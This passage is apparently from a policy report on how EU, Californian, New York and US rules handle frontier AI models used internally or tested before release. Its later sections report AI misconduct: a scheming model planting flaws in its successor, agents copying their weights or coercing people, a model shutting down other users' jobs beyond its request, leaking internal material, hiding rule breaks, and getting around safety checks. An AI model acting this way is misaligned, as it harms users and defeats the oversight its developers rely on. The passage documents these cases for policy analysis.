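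Minor versions face weaker requirements than the rule on full assessments suggests, because of how the Commission defines a model. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the main pre-training run, and anything the developer later makes from that run is still the same model. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time, so a retrained version of a model already on sale does not obviously need the assessment required before a first sale. It falls under Measure 7.6 instead, where what is required depends on whether the change is "material". That word leaves as much to the developer's judgment here as it does in Google DeepMind's policy.

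### Is a model covered if it never leaves the company?

If a developer intends to sell a model, the Code's lighter-touch evaluations also apply while its staff are using the model before release. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out the arguments for and against the Act covering a model that the company keeps to itself, and calls the question open.

The argument that the Act doesn't cover models used only inside a company rests on its wording. The Act applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the company's own use. For general-purpose models, however, it mentions only placing on the market. Its definition of these models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On this reading, a company could use a powerful model internally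 for years without having to give the EU a full assessment.

Pistillo does not find this persuasive. A developer that wants a model to do useful work inside the company will usually build it into a system with software and permissions that let it act. *Recital 97*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, treats a model as being on the market once its developer has built it into its own system and put that system into service. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, also denies these models the exemption.

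The Commission's later guidelines also count a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A coding model that writes much of a developer's commercial software might well qualify, though the Commission wants to judge such cases one by one.

A company could still try to rely on the Act's exception for models and systems that it develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. It might claim this for a model used only for AI research, which is one of the most worrying internal uses. Pistillo reads the exception narrowly, because the Act separates scientific research from research aimed at products, and helping to build the next commercial model falls into the second category. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the same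 memorandum, gives much more modest examples of the exception, such as a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies.

For the most capable models, the argument for coverage is stronger, but it has two weaknesses. It relies heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. It also requires a connection to EU territory, such as the developer using the system in the Union, staff using it there, or someone using its output there. If only employees in San Francisco use a model and its output stays with them, the Act may not apply. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative answer.

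OpenAI's legal duties for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it never released, could depend on whether the model came from the same pre-training run as GPT-6 Astra. Suppose OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra in the EU. If both models came from the same run, the Commission's definition would treat GPT-6.1 as a later stage of a model already on the market, so OpenAI would have to keep assessing it. If GPT-6.1 came from a new run, it would be a separate model that never reached the market, and OpenAI's duties would depend on how the dispute about internal use is resolved.

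### California's two reports

SB 53 expressly mentions internal use. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. Some of its duties apply to all frontier developers, but the law firm ZwillGen explains that others apply only to "large" ones with annual revenue above $500 million.

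A developer must publish a transparency report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Every developer must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.

The statute does not define "substantially modified". It requires a large developer to explain in advance, in a published safety framework, how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer can face a penalty for ignoring its own test. According to DLA Piper (2025), it must also review the framework at least once a year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

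For internal use, a large developer sends a separate summary to the Office of Emergency Services, California's emergency management agency. Morrison Foerster (2025) gives the interval as every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The two reports differ in almost every respect:

| | Transparency report | Summary of internal-use risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Large frontier developers |
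| What makes it due | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The calendar |
| What it covers | The model that the developer is deploying | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Who reads it | The public | State officials |

OpenAI did not have to publish a transparency report for GPT-6.1 Astra, because it never deployed the model. Only the summary of internal-use risk could have covered it. But the developer owes a summary of "any assessment", in the words of the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, and that does not amount to a duty to carry out a new assessment every quarter. The duty to assess comes from the framework, where the developer has to describe how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The summary may therefore contain little if the developer commits to little in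 its framework.

Three months is also long enough that the weeks between OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber abilities and the model's release could all fall between two summaries. A developer can ask for longer intervals, since the only limit is that the schedule be reasonable. The public would not see the summary, because SB 53 exempts it from the state's public records law.

A large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, or breaks its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

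### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act also covers developers' internal use of their models. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues read the act, SB 53 and the EU Code as all requiring developers to plan for the risks of internal use and report on their safeguards and the remaining risk. They are more confident about the EU than Pistillo is. They recommend that a developer write a new report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. This would be better than a quarterly summary because the report would be due when the risk begins.

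When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents to the state within 72 hours. It said the maximum penalty would be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit starting in 2028, which provides independent scrutiny that a developer's own reports cannot. Because the audit is annual, a company cannot put it off by delaying a launch. But at the pace of OpenAI's last two releases, four new versions could come out between audits, so an audit can supplement the assessment of each model but not replace it.

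### Which duties reach beyond release, and who enforces them

| Kind of duty | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Due at release | EU: full assessment before sale and a Model Report. California: transparency report. |
| Covers internal use | California: summaries for state officials. New York: internal-use risk reports, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. EU: light tests of a model that the developer intends to sell; disputed for a model that never leaves the company. |
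| Follows a calendar | EU: every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions. California: every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois: annual audit from 2028. |
| Stops at release | California's transparency report, unless the developer later modifies the model substantially. Neither the EU rules nor SB 53 as a whole stops there. |

As of late 2026, enforcement has barely begun. The EU's duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Models that were on the market before August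 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU also passed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus in July 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the package postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes software for screening job applicants.

In the United States, California's law has been in force since January. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). WXXI News reported in October that developers would have to register starting in November.

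The Commission has promised a collaborative, staged approach and says it will take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods. It may also be short of staff. In a July 2025 statement that appears with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They described an office so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody was assigned to follow developments in frontier AI.

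## What can government testers do in an access window before release?

The EU and California rules rely mainly on tests that developers run on their own models, and neither sets aside time before release for officials to run tests. In Britain and the United States, government testers get an access window shortly before release if the developer agrees.

The developer grants the access and sets most of its terms, including which version to share (early ones, in the case of GPT-4) and which safeguards stay on. A model trained to refuse requests for malware may also refuse the testers, who then learn how well the refusals work but little about how capable the model is of writing malware. They need a version with less safety training or with its filters switched off to measure that ability, and one with the finished safeguards to find out what a customer could get from the product. In a short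 window, a team may have time for only one of these tests. When the window ends, the testers report their findings and the developer decides whether to launch.

### Britain's voluntary agreements

The UK government created its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The Indian Express reports that major developers give AISI models before deployment under voluntary agreements. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organizations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release.

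AISI has an advisory role. In April 2026 a member of Parliament asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied in writing that the government believes in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. He described AISI's job as gathering evidence about the risks to inform government decisions. If the institute finds something alarming a week before launch, it can warn the developer and ministers. The warning could influence the company, which would look terrible if it ignored the warning and an attack followed, but the voluntary agreements leave the decision to launch with the company.

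### The American center and the June order

AISI's American counterpart is a small center in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration launched it as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. A new director lasted only days in April 2026, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

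Congress has never formally authorized the center. A bipartisan draft bill would do so and allow it $100 million a year, ten times its current budget, for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (June 2026).

That same week President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the leading role in testing to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to do two things within 60 days. One was to develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, with a threshold above which the NSA's director would designate a model a "covered frontier model". The other was to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

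- ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to help secure critical infrastructure, among other purposes

The window lasts at most 30 days and ends when the model is released to partners, which may happen before the public release. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The final figure looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

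The benchmark covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for designation. The order also sets out no procedure for a bad result. It states that its testing section does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance (official permission before release).

The agencies finished the framework on schedule, by August 1. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on it, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. The administration still had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even disclose that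 one took place. The public knows that Astra went through the process because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said so and called the process "productive".

### Reviews that nobody outside can check

CAISI published its assessments until June 2026, when administration officials told it to stop while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. The center kept testing models internally. Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and in November the Associated Press (AP) found that the center was still not publishing. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings, while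 others think closer ties to the president could bring it more money and attention.

The government has decent reasons to keep some details of its tests secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test questions could train its model on them. But the government could publish the test dates, the model version, the state of the safeguards and the amount of elicitation without revealing the attack methods or the questions. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell whether testers spent a month testing the model hard or an afternoon running a standard question set.

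Secrecy also makes it harder to catch the tester's own mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director helps set the threshold for a covered model and then decides which models meet it, and no outside body checks either step. It proposes that federally funded research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as independent assessors. These centers already hold defense contracts, have secure facilities and take no money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and resources, and the window is only 30 days.

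### Who gets the model first

American arrangements can also shorten the time British testers get. On September 24, 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quotes the official as calling this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

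Anthropic appears to have complied. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the company's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The Greek news site Enikos reported that Anthropic had said only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. De Zoete added that AISI had tested Astra before its release. The two cases are consistent if American testers finished with Astra early enough to leave the British some time to test it, but neither government has given the dates.

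In October, Narayan said that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so his statement does not show whether the institute had received Mythos 5.1. It also does not show how long before release AISI got any of the models. Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

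If government testers take turns and the launch date stays fixed, those who go later have less time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before launch and US agencies use their full 30 days. British testers then have ten days, including weekends. They could work at the same time as the Americans if the US government allowed it, or the developer could delay the launch.

### What fits into 30 days

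A month is long enough to learn a good deal about a model's hacking ability. OpenAI needed only a few days of evaluations before it warned about Astra. Its staff had the advantage of testing their own model with their own tools, but a well-prepared government team could run automated question sets and standard hacking exercises in the first week. Specialists would then have about three weeks to investigate any strange results.

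Some dangerous capabilities take longer to find than a 30-day window allows. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the testing. This is one anonymous account of an old model, and testers have since built better tools.

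Elicitation is one reason testers need time. A better scaffold, such as Naptime, can greatly raise a model's score, but it takes time to design. A team with a month will mostly use its existing scaffolds, which may suit the previous model better than the new one. If a much better scaffold takes three months to build, the testers will report a lower score than somebody else gets after release.

Long agentic tasks can take up much of the access window because people have to review what the model did, even if it worked quickly. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies the evaluation of agents, told the Associated Press that older methods check only the outcome, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and so can miss a serious mistake along the way. Checking every step is slow. If testers run 40 long tasks ten times each and spend an hour reading each record, they need 400 hours, or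 more than three weeks of full-time work for three people. Another model can do some of the reading, but someone then has to check its judgment.

A human uplift trial, which compares novices with and without the model, is the hardest test to fit in. To run one on laboratory skills, testers have to recruit volunteers, obtain ethical approval, arrange supervised laboratory space and wait while both groups work for days or weeks. They can do most of the preparation before the model arrives. They can even run the group without the model early, but this weakens the comparison because the two groups no longer work under the same conditions. The group using the new model cannot start until the window opens, so if its work takes six weeks, the trial cannot finish within a 30-day window.

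Government testers get more time if they start on an early version of the model, but the developer is still changing it. If they wait for the finished model and its finished safeguards, they may have only the last few days. It is probably best to run the slow tests on an early version, then briefly repeat the most worrying ones on the version that customers will get. The repeat can show that a score has changed, but it leaves little time to find out why.

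Preparation may therefore matter as much as the length of the window. An institute that is ready on the first day can spend most of its 30 days testing. That will be harder for CAISSI, which has $10 million and no permanent director. Earlier access would also help, and the June order allows it, since a developer may ask about a model that is still under development. But the order sets no deadline for asking, so the developer's staff could already have been using the model for months by then.

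### A bill that would make review compulsory

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, 2026, after Gottheimer announced it on September 18. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to write regulations for the models it covers. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. They would have to do the same before deploying a model they had substantially modified. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

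The NSA would have 30 days to review the model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it anyway if the government did not finish the review in time.

| | UK agreements | Executive order of June 2 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer take part? | No | No | Yes, for covered models |
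| Who tests? | AISI | Federal agencies, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | The NSA |
| How long do they have? | As agreed with the developer | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 30 days, plus a possible 30 |
| Which dangers? | A broad range | Cyber capability | Cyber, chemical, biological and radiological |
| Can the findings hold up a launch? | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, until the developer carries out the recommendations, unless the NSA is late |

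The bill is at an early stage. On November 17, MeriTalk reported that it had gone to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The rule on late reviews protects developers from an agency that never answers, but it also means that a staff shortage at the NSA could let a dangerous model through. If five companies each released covered models at OpenAI's recent interval of 75 days, the NSA would have two reviews under way at any time, or four if it always needed the extension. Modified versions would add more reviews. A developer could also benefit from answering the agency's questions slowly, unless the regulations paused the review period while the agency waited.

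The rule on modified models would extend the review to later updates, but Commerce would have to define "substantially" modified. The definition would need to cover updates that make a model much better at hacking after little training, without requiring a month-long NSA review of every routine update.

The bill would not have required a review of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI canceled the release. The faults that led to the cancellation are also not among the dangers that MeriTalk lists.

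### Should governments be able to insist?

Gottheimer argues for compulsory review mainly because cooperation depends on the developer. In a June statement on the executive order, he accepted that good actors had worked with the government after Anthropic announced Mythos, but said, "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm." He later added that private testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. The Associated Press notes that developers can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them. A voluntary system is least effective for the companies that most need testing, because a developer with something to hide can decline.

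Supporters of voluntary access worry about delay. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment and hinder innovation, no matter who ran it. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, defended the June order as "a common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Cooperation can also make the tests better. A company that trusts its testers may lend them engineers, switch off safeguards and tell them where its own staff saw odd behavior. A company that fears a veto has a reason to provide only what the law requires.

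AI companies have disagreed about whether testing should be mandatory. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that if there was evidence of critical national security risks, developers "should be required to test their systems" for them. Google asked for voluntary evaluations in its submission, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*. Both companies commented before the 2026 incidents in which models broke into real networks. Those incidents have strengthened the case for mandatory testing.

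Companies may also feel pressure to grant access that is officially voluntary. TechTarget suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. The US government has other powers too. Earlier in 2026, according to Business Standard, it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. A developer that values its relations with Washington might therefore delay a launch after a bad review, even though the June order doesn't require it to. Such informal pressure can work, but the public can't see when officials use it or whether they treat all companies alike.

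The two sides are partly arguing about different powers, both of which are in Gottheimer's bill. A duty to hand over models for testing would compel developers that refuse to cooperate, and would require little of the others beyond the access they already give. A power to stop a launch would add much more protection if the tests were reliable, but unreliable tests would make it a source of much more delay. Congress could pass only the testing duty and then learn how often the NSA's findings were serious enough to justify a power to stop launches.

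## What risks arise while a model is used only inside the company?

METR argued in January 2025 that three kinds of serious harm can happen before a model's release: someone steals its weights, an employee misuses it, or the model pursues goals that nobody intended. A test just before release comes too late to prevent any of these during earlier internal use. Even if Congress passed the American AI Security Act, the NSA might begin reviewing a model only after the developer's staff had used it for weeks.

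### Why a release test comes too late

A model's weights are at risk of theft as soon as training has made them worth stealing. METR points out that a developer can stop most other harms by withdrawing the model. Closing the API and ending internal use would prevent customers and staff from misusing it, but the weights would remain on the company's servers, where a thief could still get at them. A release test can show the developer how much protection the weights need, but a developer that learns this only at release may have been protecting a dangerous model too weakly since the end of training.

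Maheshwari and colleagues qualify this argument in their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They think an internal model is probably no easier for outsiders to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. Theft is therefore a risk for as long as the weights exist, not only during internal use.

Employees may misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons. METR adds that society probably does not want a few people to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. Staff may also have access to "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request because they have had no safety training. Anthropic, for example, used one in a trial of how much Claude Mythos Preview helped people with virology protocols. A dishonest employee could misuse the same version, and testing whether the public product refuses harmful requests would not measure that risk.

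A model could also cause harm without a malicious user. METR suggests that an AI agent with unintended goals might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. This could happen during training, so even a test before internal use might come too late.

METR also objects that secret development exposes the public to risks without their knowledge or consent. It gives the example of image generators without safeguards, which can make photorealistic pictures of almost anything. People who know that such a model exists can be more suspicious of pictures, which makes them harder to fool.

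METR accepts that release tests are still necessary, but considers other measures much more neglected. At a minimum, it wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also recommends forecasting a model's abilities before training, securing the weights before building anything more powerful, monitoring internal use, and giving whistleblowers stronger protection.

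METR is clearly right about the timing, but how much it matters depends on what models do inside companies and for how long. In January 2025, the public knew very little about either.

### Apollo Research's plan for internal use

Three months later, Apollo Research published a much longer treatment of the problem, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it, and argues that a system may be more dangerous inside the company than outside, for several reasons. Safeguards often make a model less capable, so staff may prefer to work without them, and the company has less commercial reason to make the model safe for employees than for customers. An internal model may also have permission to read the company's code, change it and run it.

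Stix and colleagues are most concerned about models that do AI research. A "scheming" model, which secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, could plant hidden flaws in its successor while appearing to work normally. If the company used that successor to build the next model, the flaws could spread through several generations before anyone noticed. The researchers also worry that very rapid progress in secret could give one company enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

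They make five recommendations to AI companies:

- Extend safety policies to internal use, and test a model for scheming, and for its ability to evade control, before staff can use it.
- Write rules on which employees and AI systems may use the model, and for what work.
- Set up a team to run the tests and enforce the limits, and a separate board to decide whether internal use may begin.
- Give selected staff and government agencies a system card before internal use.
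- Prepare emergency plans with governments.

The separate board is probably the most useful of these ideas, because the people who want to use a new model should not be the only ones deciding whether it is safe. The board could consist of independent experts or, for models that raise national security concerns, government officials. Stix and colleagues admit that an outside board can fail, since its value depends on its authority and on whether others can overrule or disband it.

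Much of the report was speculative when it appeared. It acknowledged that there was no public evidence of what permissions internal models had, and it cited evidence that companies were not monitoring internal use. Both points are now out of date. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes staff using Mythos Preview heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work. Their uses included model training and security, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions Anthropic was worried about. OpenAI said that other models had played a significant role in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for the company (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

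The report therefore seems to have been broadly right about the work and permissions companies would give their models. Much less evidence supports its scheming scenario. Anthropic did not believe that Mythos Preview had dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it rated the overall risk as very low, though higher than for earlier models.

### What Anthropic learned from using Mythos Preview

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview before widespread internal use, as METR recommends. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so the company held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff an early version. Anthropic says this was the first time it had done so. The model passed, and internal use began on February 24, 2026.

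The company then saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use. In one, an early version of the model posted internal technical material on a public web page, which the user had not wanted. In another, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down every other user's similar jobs. In rare cases, early versions also tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Anthropic admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" from these versions when it first deployed them internally.

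The tests had missed the problem partly because they could not easily imitate long sessions on computers connected to a network. Propensity tests were also misleading. They showed that Mythos Preview behaved better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic still thinks it does. But the new model was more capable and staff supervised it less closely, so its rare mistakes could do more damage.

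Nearly all the incidents involved early versions of the model, and Anthropic changed the model's training in response. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to finish its tasks by unacceptable means and had no hidden goal. The company is judging its own model, but it had little to gain by publishing such an embarrassing account.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar experience. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that existing tests had not captured, so the company paused access and made improvements before partly restoring it.

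These cases support METR's claim that internal use can be dangerous, but they also show that testing a model beforehand is not enough. A one-day review did not predict what Mythos Preview would do over several weeks of ordinary work. Some faults may appear only when people use a model for real tasks, so even after a model passes a test, a company has good reason to begin with few users, narrow permissions and close monitoring.

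### How long does internal use last?

Maheshwari and colleagues report that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its public announcement. The dates support this, since February 24 to April 7 is 42 days. The evidence for other models is less complete, and the published periods do not all measure the same thing.

| Model | Published period | What the period measures | Source |
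|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About six months | Internal use and safety testing together | Maheshwari and colleagues |
| Voice Engine, OpenAI's speech model | More than a year, from late 2022 to early 2024 | Time from finished model to public availability, including safety research | Stix and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Three weeks | METR's access for outside testing | Maheshwari and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42 days | Practical use by staff, with testing alongside | Anthropic |
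| GPT-6 Astra | "Weeks" | Practical use by staff | OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* |

Using a model for real work carries different risks from testing it. A test can go wrong, especially if the model is good at hacking, but it usually involves a small team and an environment built for the purpose. In real work, many employees give the model tasks and access to the systems it needs. At OpenAI, for example, marketing and developer teams used Astra to help edit three hours of video, and engineers used it to find the cause of slow sessions in the company's coding product.

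Only Mythos Preview has a published start date for widespread staff use and a published end date. Astra launched 27 days after OpenAI's August 7 warning, but that gap does not show how long staff used it. Some had probably started earlier, and OpenAI paused any internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

Maheshwari and colleagues say that the internal period has become shorter since GPT-4. They cite three weeks for GPT-5, but acknowledge in a footnote that this was only how long METR had access and that internal testing may have lasted longer. The figures therefore don't establish a trend in either direction.

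The six-week figure also depends on what counts as release. On April 7, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and it did not plan to make the model generally available. If only general availability counts as release, Mythos Preview's internal period never ended. The public later got Claude Fable 5 instead, a configuration of a newer model, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

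Developers could settle most of these questions with almost no effort by stating in each system card the date employees first used the model for practical work and the date its use spread through the company.

### Models that nobody plans to release

A release gate doesn't require testing of a model that its developer never plans to release. One such model, an internal OpenAI research prototype, played a key role in the July 2026 security incident affecting Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, 2026; Fortune, 2026). OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype publicly and has since deactivated it.

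Developers may eventually have strong commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Stix and colleagues argue that a company able to automate its own researchers might gain more from the resulting progress than from selling access to the model. It would also avoid giving competitors the same help. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Stix and colleagues infer that the company will very likely keep all its earlier models internal, including some that others might consider as capable as a human.

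The leading developers have continued to release their models so far. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it described as its most capable model. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to hide its best work. But outsiders cannot tell from a list of releases how many stronger models a company has withheld, and they did not know about the research prototype until something had gone wrong.

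Released models can also have internal versions that the public never gets. Maheshwari and colleagues count a public model as in internal use if staff have a version with greater capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. A company might test its public model thoroughly and still know little about what the internal version would do with access to the company's training systems.

Some safety policies cover models used only inside the company, including OpenAI's rule for agentic systems. A developer can also publish a detailed assessment without making a model generally available, as Anthropic did with its full system card for Mythos Preview. But that card came out six weeks after widespread internal use began, and Anthropic was giving the model to outside partners at the time. A model with no outside users might never get a system card.

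### Is a model safer inside the company?

One reasonable reply to METR is that a company knows who its employees are, so it can vet them, record what they ask the model to do, and withdraw access from anyone who behaves suspiciously. It cannot do this nearly as well with millions of customers, so when deliberate misuse is the main concern, internal use is probably much safer than release. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest that a company could prove it has taken these precautions by reporting to regulators how many people have each level of access, how it vets them, and how often they break security rules.

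This reply does not help much with a model that acts badly by itself. The incidents with Mythos Preview happened while staff were using it for ordinary work, and a capable agent can take many actions for a few people. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, sometimes got around safety checks during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. That rate is low, but it still allows up to 100 cases per million responses.

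Secrecy also has some security value, as METR concedes. Thieves are less likely to target a model if they don't know that it exists or what it can do. But secrecy does not protect the model from employees, who already know about it. A company can also keep a model secret from the public while still informing the government. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that developers detail their defenses against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, since publishing those details could help a malicious employee.

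The best reason to hold a model back is to give defenders time. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, so the company gave it to a few partners who could find and repair such flaws before attackers had a similar tool. A delay helps defenders only if the developer shares the model with them in the meantime. If nobody outside the company can use it, most of the flaws in everyone else's software will remain.

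*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 blog post, argues that long delays may do more harm than good. While the public waits, the developer can use its best model to build a better one, and the gap between internal and public models grows. Suppose a company completes a new model every two months. If it releases each one two months after completion, the public is one model behind. If it waits six months, the public is three models behind, and releasing the newest model would bring three generations of improvement at once. Governments, businesses and defenders would have had no chance to adapt to the models in between.

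The post is mainly concerned with a model that automates AI research. It argues that whoever controls such a model, or the model itself if its goals are bad, will determine what the next generation is like. The most important mistake may already have been made by the time that generation is ready for a release test. The post therefore favors releasing models that can nearly or fully automate AI research before companies use them for that research. Release would also prevent a small group from having the most capable AI to itself and let outside researchers study the models.

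The post concedes that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, but expresses less confidence about the effect over one to five years. It says the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up AI research elsewhere, because competitors can use a new model in their own work or train on its output. It calls its recommendation tentative. Its concern that laws such as SB 53 delay releases seems overstated for SB 53, since a developer can write most of a transparency report while its tests are running.

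The disagreement depends partly on which danger is being considered. A few months' delay can be very valuable if software companies use it to repair serious flaws. It helps less against biological weapons if nobody can develop and distribute better defenses in that time, although the post notes that refusals can reduce this risk without hurting defenders much. Delaying the public release does not help if the main danger is a model that does AI research with little supervision.

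A stricter release test can therefore widen the gap if internal use continues as before. The post recommends delaying release only if the developer also slows development and internal use. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the danger of a model taking unauthorized actions applies to internal development as well as to release, and that the company delayed parts of both for Astra while it strengthened its safeguards. It paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. These delays were expensive, and OpenAI accepted them only after a serious incident and a warning from its own tests.

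## How much can capability change between two releases?

Between releases, a developer's internal models can become more capable than the last model it tested for public release. How much more capable depends on the time between releases and how fast capability is growing. Launch dates are public, so anyone can calculate the time between releases, but the rate of growth is much harder to measure.

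### One developer's launches

Anthropic launched 15 models for general use between late September 2025 and early November 2026, just over one a month. Its Haiku models are small and cheap, Sonnet and Opus are larger, and Fable is its top line for the public. The dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and, for Fable 5.2, *Claude Platform release notes*.

| Launch | Model | Days since the previous launch |
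|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | – |
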